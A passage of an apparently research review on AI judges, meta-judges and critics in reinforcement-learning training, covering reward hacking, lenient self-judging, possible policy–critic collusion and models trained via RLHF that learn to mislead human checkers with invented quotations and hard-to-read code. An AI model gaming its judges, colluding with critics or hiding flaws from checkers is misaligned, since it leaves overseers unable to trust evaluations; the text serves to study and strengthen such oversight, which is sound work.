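The meta-verifier's instructions tell it to ignore omissions. If the verifier reports no flaws, the meta-verifier must treat the verifier's analysis of errors as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. The verifier in the last row of the table loses its reward only because an expert had scored the proof 0. All the pressure to find hidden flaws therefore comes from the proof's label and depends on that label being accurate.

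The generator, which writes the proofs, has no expert label to answer to. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, and its reward is

0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × closeness of the self-assigned score to the verifier's × grade for the self-assessment,

provided the format is correct. Shao and colleagues added the second term because the generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. The table shows what the formula pays, again assuming accurate grades for the self-assessment.

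| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | Finds no flaw, scores itself 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the verifier notices | 0 | Names the flaw, scores itself 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, and the verifier notices | 0 | Finds no flaw, scores itself 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses it | 1 | Finds no flaw, scores itself 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses it | 1 | Names the flaw, scores itself 0 | 0.76 |

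The self-assessment term rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only where the verifier is right. If the verifier detects a flaw, the generator gets a higher reward for admitting it than for denying it, but admitting a flaw that the verifier misses lowers the generator's reward by 0.24.

The proof labels also stopped coming from experts. As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and human annotation took longer. In the last two rounds of training, an automated procedure replaced the annotators:

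1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a legitimate flaw, the proof gets a label of 1. Proofs that fit neither case go to an expert or out of the dataset.

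This works well for flaws that the verifier finds only occasionally. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of spotting a certain flaw, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 analyses will report it. The team used 64 analyses when searching for proofs to hard problems. The majority vote similarly removes an invented flaw that the meta-verifier confirms only occasionally. If each assessment wrongly confirms the flaw 20% of the time, a majority of five will do so about 6% of the time.

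Repetition doesn't help with consistent mistakes. If each assessment wrongly confirms an invented flaw 60% of the time, a majority of five will confirm it 68% of the time. And if each analysis has only a 0.1% chance of spotting a real flaw, all 64 will miss it 94% of the time, and the proof will get a label of 1. That label becomes training data. If a later version of the verifier does spot the flaw and scores the proof 0, it gets no reward, while a version that reports no flaw gets the full reward. The procedure can therefore train the verifier to keep missing the flaw while the generator is learning which proofs get through.

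Shao and colleagues found that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Experts also graded the finished system's best proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 verification attempts. Blind spots evidently didn't ruin training on competition mathematics. But these results come from the whole system with a very large search, so they don't isolate the meta-verifier's contribution. They also don't show how accurate the labels would be on problems where experts can't check the proofs.

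### Telling the meta-judge what to look for

A meta-judge can penalise omissions if it is given the flaws the critic should have found. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a proof verifier this way in *AdvancedMathBench*. Experts read each proof to the end and recorded the first fatal error and any minor errors, along with suggested corrections. The meta-judge, gpt-oss-120b, compared the verifier's analysis with these notes and graded the verifier's verdict, the errors it covered and its reasons. A verifier that missed the fatal error would lose marks even if all its comments were accurate. Comparing two analyses is fairly easy, and the meta-judge agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

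The team collected about 2,000 expert annotations in all for training and tested each version of the verifier on 94 other proofs:

| Version of the verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict alone | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
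| With repaired, valid proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting only if eight passes all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons helped it reject more invalid proofs without rejecting more valid ones. But the test set is so small that the 4.8-point difference amounts to fewer than five proofs. Better training data and the eight passes produced larger gains. Kong and colleagues used the verifier to grade a benchmark and didn't train a policy against it, so we don't know how well it would resist exploitation.

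If the eight passes in the table's last row erred independently at the rates in the row above, they would let through almost no invalid proofs and only about 19% of valid ones. They actually let through 15% of the invalid proofs and 79% of the valid ones, so passes by the same model mostly reach the same verdicts. The automated labelling in DeepSeekMath-V2 also depends on repeated passes.

Most of the errors that existing models miss are errors in reasoning. When GPT-5.5 checked proofs for the same benchmark, 99 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted had faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or an incomplete or badly connected argument. Finding such errors often means following the whole argument, which is harder than checking one line. Even when GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reasons did not match the experts' in about a quarter of cases.

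A judge's reasons matter even when the policy is rewarded only for the verdict, because bad reasons can reveal that the verdict depends on the wrong features. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly preferred the kinder of two replies, but its stated reason was that the reply used a bulleted list. A policy trained against this judge might learn to write more lists instead of kinder replies.

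Lai and colleagues found that such cases were common and that training on verdicts alone could make them more common. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to choose the better of two answers. When they rewarded only the verdict, the judge's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had the wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. In another run, they rewarded the judge only if its verdict was correct and a meta-judge found that its reasons matched a reference explanation. Its accuracy reached 76.3%, and the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons fell to 29.2%.

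The team then trained policies against these judges. The starting policy averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks. It reached 59.1 with the untrained judge, 59.4 with the judge trained on verdicts and 61.7 with the judge trained on verdicts and reasons. In another comparison, two judges were equally accurate, but one gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts and the other for 40.0%. Reward rose steadily against both, but the policy trained against the first judge got much worse while the other policy kept improving. This is the most direct evidence that checking a judge's reasons can help the policy, although several of the benchmarks also use model judges.

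The reference explanations came mostly from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which was given the correct verdicts. In the benchmark tests, Gemini 3 Pro also graded whether a judge's reasons matched these explanations. It scored best by this measure, giving the wrong reasons for only 5.6% of its correct verdicts. Some of that advantage may come from grading its own reasons against explanations it had mostly written. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) object more generally that a critique can differ from a reference and still be sound, or resemble it and rest on a false claim.

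Their alternative needs no reference explanation. Without seeing the critique, one model reads the question and both answers and lists the issues that should decide between them. The critique then gets separate scores for making supported claims, covering the listed issues and reaching a verdict that follows from its claims. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 76.2 on one benchmark and 52.0 on another, compared with 73.5 and 48.3 for a judge trained on the same data with verdicts alone. The method penalises a critique for omitting an issue only if the first model listed that issue.

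Rewarding a critic only for coverage would create the opposite problem. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied programs that decide whether to allow an action, such as an agent's use of a tool. They trained a model to explain each decision by naming the features of the situation that determined it. They could compute the right features exactly from the program, which gave them a true score for every explanation. Training on that score raised it from 0.73 to 0.87. When they instead rewarded the model only for naming enough features to determine the decision, it learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. It earned 0.94 from this flawed reward while the true score fell to 0.67. A critic needs a penalty for invented problems as well as missed ones, or it can avoid one kind of error by committing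 the other.

### Where does the regress stop?

If a judge needs a meta-judge, the meta-judge may need a judge too. Developers have to end the chain somewhere, and some level needs a source of correction other than another model's opinion. Experts' notes provide this for the verifier in *AdvancedMathBench*. In DeepSeekMath-V2, experts graded both the early proofs and the verifier's early analyses, so the developers didn't need a fourth model. But those grades become less relevant as the generator's proofs change.

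An earlier experiment used no new labels at any level. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote answers, scored them out of 5 and then, as a meta-judge, chose the better of two of its own judgements. The researchers used the winning judgements to train its judging. At first, when two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. The average score that the judge gave to a fixed model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. The researchers then trained only the policy for the last two rounds.

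The meta-judge had come to favor judgments that gave high scores, and nothing in the loop could correct it. The policy's win rate on a public benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, still rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for a version without the meta-judge. A policy can improve over a short run even while its chain of judges is drifting, because it needs only a roughly correct ranking of its answers. But as scores bunch up near the maximum, the judge is less able to separate better answers from worse ones. The judge's agreement with human rankings also improved at first and then slipped back.

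High agreement between levels could mean that the upper level finds the task easier to get right, or only that it finds it easier to agree. Wen and colleagues' experiments with models allow a partial test, because they sorted the cases by whether the two pieces of work a model had to judge were right or wrong. The table shows how often a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters then gave the correct answer:

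| The two inputs | First critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 46.5% | 51.1% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |

At higher levels, the model got somewhat better at choosing between inputs that disagreed, but the larger change was that it more often went along with inputs that were both right or both wrong. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did this from the first level, correcting two wrong inputs only 1% to 2% of the time. A meta-judge that did the same would pass any flawed answer that the levels below it had passed. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Oliveira, 2026) also lists biases shared by judge and meta-judge as a main unsolved problem.

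A critique is more clearly easier to judge when it contains something the judge can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique as valid only if it comes with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can confirm within a fixed budget. In the picture problem, the claim that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, not 31, is its own witness.

No such witness exists for the claim that a solution has no flaws. To check that claim, the meta-judge has to look for flaws itself, which is the critic's job. *ScalePRM* (2025) instructs the model reviewing a verification to do this by re-examining every step and reporting whether the verifier missed an error. Shao and colleagues observe that meta-verification is easier than finding flaws from scratch, but this is partly because their rules leave missed flaws out of the assessment. A meta-judge that also checks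 for missed flaws loses much of that advantage, and it is likely to miss the same flaws as the critic if the two models share blind spots.

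## Do the policy and its critics learn to collude?

There is very little direct evidence that a policy and its critics learn to collude. In the clearest cases where a judge became lenient during training, it shared weights with the model it was judging, and the leniency seems to have spread through those weights. Collusion is possible in principle when a policy and critic both get more reward if the critic leaves flaws unreported, but few experiments have created those conditions.

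### Three explanations for a silent critic

Suppose a critic reads the picture problem solution that ends in 31 and reports no flaw. One explanation is collusion, in which the critic leaves out a flaw it could report because silence earns both models more reward than honest criticism would.

Shared weights can also produce what looks like collusion. If one model plays both roles, an update that makes it more confident as a policy may also make it more approving as a critic, even if neither role gains from what the other does. The third explanation is shared error, where the critic misses a flaw for the same reason the policy made it.

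Three tests would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Test | Collusion | Shortcut through shared weights | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the solution to the critic as it was before joint training | Reports the flaw | Reports the flaw | Misses the flaw |
| Repeat the training with separate weights | Silence returns | Silence does not return | Silence returns |
| Repeat the training with opposed rewards | Silence does not return | Silence may return | Silence returns |

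Real results would be less clear-cut. The earlier critic might miss a flaw because the policy has since learned to hide it better. Training a critic with rewards opposed to the policy's might also teach it to find flaws it used to miss.

A judge can learn to collude only if it is being trained. The judge in the single-judge runs of Kenton and colleagues was frozen, so its increasingly superficial evaluations can't be a sign that it learned to collude with the policy.

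### When collusion pays

Suppose the judge accepts the wrong solution in six of eight verdicts if the critic stays silent, and in none if the critic points out the faulty sum. Silence then raises the policy's reward from 0 to 0.75. Its effect on the critic depends on the reward rule:

| Critic's reward | If it names the flaw | If it stays silent | Gain from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the policy's reward | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
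| Average of the other two rules | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same as the policy's reward | 0 | 0.75 | +0.75 |

More generally, let r be the policy's reward and w the weight that the critic's reward gives to the policy's success:

critic's reward = w × r + (1 − w) × (1 − r).

When w is above 1/2, silence raises the critic's own reward. At lower values, silence lowers the critic's reward, but the policy might be able to make up the loss. The two rewards add up to 1 − w + 2wr, so for any positive w, silence produces a joint gain that the models could in principle divide. When w is 0, as in debate training, the total is always 1, so the policy would have to give up its entire gain from silence to compensate the critic. This remains true over many rounds, because the total is fixed in each one.

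If the critic does learn to stay silent on every answer, the policy is effectively training against the judge alone. The critic then gives no protection against the kinds of hacking seen with a single judge.

### A supervisor who sides with the worker

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; revised version published 1986) analyses a hierarchy with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample of the worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. The owner sees only that the pieces have arrived.

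If the owner can observe every payment, a fixed wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner can then use the reports to set the worker's pay. But if the worker can secretly pay the engineer, the two do better by underreporting faults and sharing the extra pay. In this example the reports become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. The result is less extreme if the owner can observe some outcome related to quality and tie the engineer's pay to it.

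Tirole notes that the compensation for colluding is usually a favour, because money is easier to detect. For example, workers may avoid causing trouble for a foreman who protects them. Long relationships help enforce such arrangements, which is one reason to use outside consultants, move officials between posts or have anonymous referees review papers.

The argument applies only partly to language models. Its first premise, that the supervisor knows something the owner doesn't, often holds, since a critic may be able to find a flaw that the judge would miss.

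The premise that the policy can compensate the critic usually fails. Only the reward formula changes a model's behaviour in training, so money and favours have no effect. The policy can therefore compensate the critic only if the formula makes the critic's reward depend on something the policy does. The fixed wage doesn't carry over to training either, because a critic that always earned the same reward would learn nothing.

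Collusion is also hard to enforce through repeated interaction, because GRPO normally credits a critique only with the reward from its own exchange. If a critic gave up reward on one problem in return for more on the next, its critique on the first would get a lower advantage, and training would discourage the habit. But the policy and critic interact thousands of times, so they can still adapt to each other whenever doing so raises reward in the same exchange.

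Tirole's argument assumes that the supervisor and worker are separate parties with separate incomes. Shared weights undermine that assumption, because what the model learns in one role can change how it behaves in the other, without either role compensating the other. This can also help, since a model that learns to find errors may make fewer of them. The argument fits best when the policy and critic have separate weights and each can affect the other's reward.

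*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between a supervisor who misreports what an inspection found and one who agrees in advance not to inspect. If a critic's private reasoning identifies the faulty sum but its critique leaves it out, that is evidence that the critic withheld something. If the reasoning never examines the sum, all three explanations for the omission remain possible.

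### Rewarding the critic for a better revision

A policy and critic can share a goal without any opportunity to collude. For example, the policy can revise its answer after reading the critique, with the critic rewarded if the revised answer is correct. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, call their version CTRL. The critic and the policy both started as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 programming model. They trained only the critic, rewarding it when the revised program passed all the unit tests. The critic gained nothing by staying silent about a real bug, because the tests would still fail.

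The critic first learned to imitate critiques written with the help of test results, and was then trained with GRPO. The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. Its middle columns give percentages of all programs.

| Critic | Programs that pass after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Macro-F1 of the critic's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
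| None | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Before training | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 61.19 |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 68.55 |
| After GRPO | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 69.10 |

GRPO made the critiques much more useful but barely improved the critic's verdicts on the original programs. The reward didn't depend directly on those verdicts, so a critic could misjudge the original program and still earn reward by describing a method that works. The average similarity between original and revised programs was 0.313 with the trained critic, compared with 0.482 when the untrained model criticised its own work. This suggests that the trained critic often prompted a substantial rewrite.

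The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger policy it had never trained with. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one revision and 25.45% after five. This improvement would be unlikely if the critiques relied on conventions the critic shared only with the policy it trained with.

*Critique-RL* examined the weakness in the verdicts more closely. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 critic with 3 billion parameters alongside a frozen policy on school mathematics problems. They tried three rewards, all based on an answer key:

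- 1 if the revised answer was right, and 0 otherwise
- the correctness of the revised answer minus the correctness of the original
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. It protected right answers but corrected too few wrong ones. The third made it too aggressive, so it corrected more errors but also led the policy to abandon more right answers. None of the three made the critic better at recognising both right and wrong answers.

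A simple calculation shows why the rewards encourage different behavior. Suppose the critic can't tell whether certain answers are right, and 70% of them are. Asking for a change fixes 30% of the wrong answers and breaks 30% of the right ones, so it fixes 9% of these answers and breaks 21%. Under the first reward, asking for a change lowers the critic's average reward by 0.12. The third reward subtracts only 0.2 for each broken answer, so asking for a change raises the average by 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.21, or about 0.05. The second reward gives the same result as the first, because the amount it subtracts for a given answer doesn't depend on what the critic writes.

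The cautious critic was approving wrong answers because of its own reward. It might seem to be protecting the policy, but the policy wasn't training and had nothing to offer in return.

The remedy had two stages. In the first, the critic earned reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second, its reward was

correctness of the revised answer + 0.2 × correctness of the verdict − penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic.

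The table compares this with the researchers' own runs of CTRL on the same problems:

| Problems and size of the policy | Accuracy with no critic | Accuracy with CTRL | Accuracy with two stages | Correct verdicts with CTRL | Correct verdicts with two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3 billion | 36.90% | 46.14% | 48.60% | 69.29% | 82.80% |
| MATH, 7 billion | 45.74% | 53.86% | 58.40% | 71.42% | 85.20% |
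| GSM8K, 3 billion | 66.03% | 70.58% | 75.89% | 76.71% | 87.44% |
| GSM8K, 7 billion | 75.66% | 81.35% | 87.72% | 83.44% | 90.43% |

Compared with CTRL, the two-stage method improved the verdicts more than the revised answers in every row. Rewarding the verdict seems to matter more than having a separate first stage. With the smaller model on MATH, 79.7% of verdicts were still correct when the first stage was skipped, because the second stage also rewarded correct verdicts. When the first stage was kept but the second had no verdict reward or drift penalty, 77.7% were correct.

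Both methods used a source of truth to decide whether the revision was correct. If a judge decided instead, the critic and policy could both be rewarded for revisions the judge wrongly accepted. For example, the critic might suggest a more authoritative tone, and the policy could earn more reward by adopting it without fixing the error.

### A judge that checks itself

In the two clearest cases of growing leniency, one set of weights both produced the work and scored it. In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes its reasoning and then answers "YES" or "NO" on whether an answer meets each item on a list of criteria. A copy of the judge, updated to match it after every training step, acts as the meta-judge. The meta-judge checks the reasoning against a separate list of criteria for good judging, and its score is the judge's reward, which uses no human labels.

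In the first version, the copy also answered "YES" or "NO" for each criterion, and the reward was the share of "YES" answers. Liu and colleagues describe the problem with the equation

reward = a × quality of the reasoning + b × tendency to say "YES" + noise.

If training makes the judge say "YES" more often, the updated copy will tend to do the same, and the reward rises even if the reasoning is no better. In a second version, the copy read the same evidence but gave the whole judgement a single score from 0 to 4. This made b smaller, though not necessarily zero. The table shows the changes between steps 10 and 100:

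| Output of the copy | Change in the judge's "YES" rate | Change in reward | Change in the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" or "NO" for each criterion | +0.061 | +0.233 | +0.001 |
| One score from 0 to 4 | −0.012 | +0.172 | +0.063 |

In the first version, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 while accuracy stayed flat. This is a shortcut, not collusion, because the copy earns no reward and so can't gain from being lenient. The shared words are a plausible cause, but the second version also replaced many small decisions with one overall score. A cleaner test would keep the separate decisions and have the copy say "YES" when it finds a fault. If the shared words were responsible, more "YES" answers would lower the scores.

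The explanation is also incomplete, because rewards are compared within a group. If the copy raised its scores equally for every judgement, it wouldn't favour any of them. For the judge to learn to answer "YES" more often, the copy must have given higher scores to judgements with more "YES" answers. Copying the weights could then have made the copy give higher scores in general.

### Knowing when to stop

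Changing the output format didn't make the process safe indefinitely. For a judge with 9 billion parameters, most measures improved until about step 130 and then got worse:

| Measure | Before training | About step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 prompts with difficult criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on 100 prompts with all their criteria | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
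| Agreement with doctors on medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

A developer who watched only the first measure would have kept training. Liu and colleagues therefore used human-verified labels on those 100 difficult prompts to calculate a stopping score:

stopping score = (judge's accuracy + 2 × (1 − copy's error)) ÷ 3.

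The copy's error is the average distance between its scores and the human-verified ones, divided by 4. This error counts twice because training depends on the difference between two scores, whose errors can add up. The stopping score peaked at 0.742 near step 130 because the copy's scores became less accurate after that.

The 95% interval for the peak was wide, from 0.685 to 0.797, though repeating the selection on parts of the data always gave step 130 or 140. The peak value implies that the copy's scores were still off by about one point out of four on average. One judge with 27 billion parameters declined less clearly after its peak, keeping most of its gains to the end of training.

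Training with a frozen copy of the starting model as the checker was much less effective, reaching 62.7% on the difficult criteria. A separate checker with 27 billion parameters did nearly as well as the updated copy on those criteria, at 73.1%, and slightly better on summaries and on comparisons between answers. It did worse on medical answers, at 79.8%. The updated copy is useful when no stronger checker is available, but these results don't show that sharing weights is better in general.

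### When the policy marks its own work

The same problem can damage the policy directly. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as length limits and required words. Before training began, another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each request into a checklist. The model in training then scored its own answers item by item, and training updated the same weights for both roles. By step 400, its score on IFEval, which uses a program to check such instructions, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The model increasingly approved every item whether or not the answer satisfied it, which the researchers call always-yes collapse.

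A separate comparison suggests that shared error wasn't the main cause. When a frozen copy of the starting model did the scoring, the trained policy was at 73.83% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it started. The frozen copy presumably had the same initial blind spots, so the large decline probably came from updating the judge along with the policy. The comparison isn't exact, because the runs had different lengths and may have differed in other ways.

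Dash and colleagues added three safeguards. The model trained as a judge on examples with known labels. It also trained on recent answers, using its own verdicts as labels when repeated verdicts mostly agreed. A penalty applied when it approved items in answers that had failed the full checklist. The best combination reached 77.0%, but these runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that the safeguards would prevent a collapse by step 400. A separate 20-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 82.4% after 200 steps without any safeguards.

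### Where collusion could still appear

Neither of these cases shows two models learning to protect each other for mutual gain. CTRL and *Critique-RL* couldn't have shown it either, because the policy was frozen and a program or answer key determined the reward. Debate training removes most of the incentive to collude by giving the debaters opposed rewards. Kenton and colleagues instructed both debaters to try to mislead the judge, so that behaviour isn't evidence that training leads to collusion.

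Some newer designs come closer to the conditions in Tirole's argument. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates between training the critic and training the policy for three rounds. The critic writes four critiques of an answer, the policy revises the answer after each one, and gpt-oss-120b scores the critiques. A critique earns more if it is valid, addresses the right problem and leads the policy to make the suggested change, so the critic's reward depends partly on the policy's behaviour. A critic might learn to request small changes that the policy readily makes and not mention serious flaws that are harder to fix. Rewarding validity and relevance should discourage this, but a model also judges those qualities.

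A direct test for collusion would be to train a policy and a critic with separate weights on a reward from the same judge, using problems whose answer key is hidden from all three. A second run would change only the critic's reward, so that the critic gains what the policy loses. It would be strong evidence of collusion if the critic stopped reporting flaws in the first run but not the second, and if an earlier checkpoint of the critic could still find those flaws in the policy's latest answers.

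## Does training make wrong answers harder to criticise?

Training can make wrong answers harder for people to catch, even when they put the same effort into checking. There is less evidence about model critics. In one experiment, a strong model still spotted flaws in solutions written to fool a weaker model. In theory, a policy could also write arguments containing errors that neither it nor the critic can locate.

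### Why a critic might find less to say

A critic may report fewer flaws because the answers have improved. If the answers are still wrong, they may have less obvious flaws or make fewer claims that anyone can check. They may also use methods that take more work to check than the critic can do, such as a count thousands of lines long.

To rule out the first explanation, researchers can keep the critic fixed, use the gold label to pick out the wrong answers, and compare this rate before and after training:

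detection rate = wrong answers in which the critic names a real flaw ÷ all wrong answers.

The critic has to name a real flaw, because otherwise a critic that condemned every answer would score 100%.

The rate can still fall even if no answer has become harder to criticise. Suppose a policy gets 60 of 100 problems wrong, and the critic finds 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. Training then corrects 30 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else:

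| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 70% |
| After training | 10 | 20 | 50% |

The policy got 30 problems wrong both before and after training, and the detection rate on those problems was 50% both times. The comparison should therefore use only problems of this kind.

Other measurements can help separate the remaining explanations. Counting the checkable claims in each answer shows whether there is less in it to criticise. If the critic recognises the flaw once someone points to the right step, the flaw was well hidden. If the critic finds the flaw only when given more time, the answer takes more work to check. Both can be true of the same answer, so these two explanations will often overlap.

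Wu and colleagues came close to this test in their programming runs, where a frozen critic's tests exposed bugs less often as training went on. But their figure seems to cover all programs, correct ones included, so part of the fall may have happened because the programs got better.

### Larger models and harder answers

An early study compared models of different sizes instead of one model before and after training. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned five OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a helpful critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

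People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30% of the best models'. Larger models may simply have written better summaries, so the team also looked only at summaries in which people had found a flaw. The same critic wrote helpful critiques of these less often when they came from a larger model, so the flaws themselves seem to have become harder to criticise.

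The larger models' ability to criticise improved even faster, so they were better overall at finding flaws in their own work. Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether this would still hold if models learned both to answer and to critique through reinforcement learning. Their models learned only by imitating people, so training didn't reward summaries for escaping criticism.

The study also shows that human approval is a poor gold label. People working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the best model's summaries, and in 78% when they could also read eight critiques written by the model. In summaries that other people had written to contain a subtle flaw, they found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques.

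### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is wrong and still be unable to say why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities by the quality of the answers they lead to:

- **Generating** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **Detecting** is the quality of the answer the model picks from two, based on how likely it thinks each one is to contain a flaw.
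- **Explaining** is the quality of the answer picked from two when the model criticises both and a person judges how serious each criticism is.

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. Choosing perfectly between two answers to each question would raise accuracy to 75%, because both are wrong a quarter of the time. If choosing using the model's own error detection raises accuracy to 70% and choosing using its critiques raises it to 60%, the gap between detecting and explaining errors is 10 points. The critiques then leave out some of the information the model has about which answers are wrong.

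The models could usually detect flaws in their own answers, except on tasks they couldn't do at all. On summaries, they were better at detecting flaws than at explaining them, and this gap was about the same for small and large models. The same was true of a logic task in which the model had to make every part of a formula true. On addition and reading comprehension, choosing answers by critiques worked better than choosing them by detection, possibly because a person or program checked the critiques, which gave the model extra help.

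Part of the gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws. The team suggests that a detector could recognise a particular person's writing style and predict criticism because that person's work tends to attract it. This would improve its predictions without helping it write a useful critique.

If a policy trains against written critiques, wrong answers that the critic doubts but can't fault would keep earning reward, so training could make them more common. A judge that was also given the critic's estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong might reward fewer of them.

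### People as the fixed critic

The closest match to the test uses people in place of the critic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each and asked people to check answers the models gave before and after training. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The checkers had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know which version of the model they were checking.

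The reward came from an automatic stand-in for human approval. For the questions, the team used either a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. For the programs, they first watched how people checked code. People usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

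In all three runs, people approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
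| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column includes only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to training removing the obvious errors. On the passage questions, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers after training.

Less careful checking doesn't explain the change either. People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

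The trained model's arguments were more consistent and used evidence more persuasively. One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong option with a general argument about publishers saving money. After training, it defended the same option with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a checker cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

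The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. They also passed the tests people wrote, which the model had never seen. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the checker tried but 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version failed the checker's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

A control run suggests that the reward is the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. In 2026 experiments that used a frozen language model as the judge, Zhou also found that training on the judge's approval made wrong answers more convincing.

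The time limits may have made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so checkers had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming result comes from only ten students, and the reward in that experiment was easy to exploit because it came from two simple tests. However, the reward predicted people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdict predicted another's.

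People in this study had no model critic to help them. Some of the new flaws were hard for a hurried reader to catch but would be easy for a critic. For example, a program can search the passage for an invented quotation. Other flaws, such as a subtle mistake about cause and effect, might fool a critic too. The study shows that wrong answers became harder for people to catch, but not how much harder they would be for a critic to catch.

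### Solutions that become hard to follow

Answers can also become harder to check when there is no judge to fool. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably.

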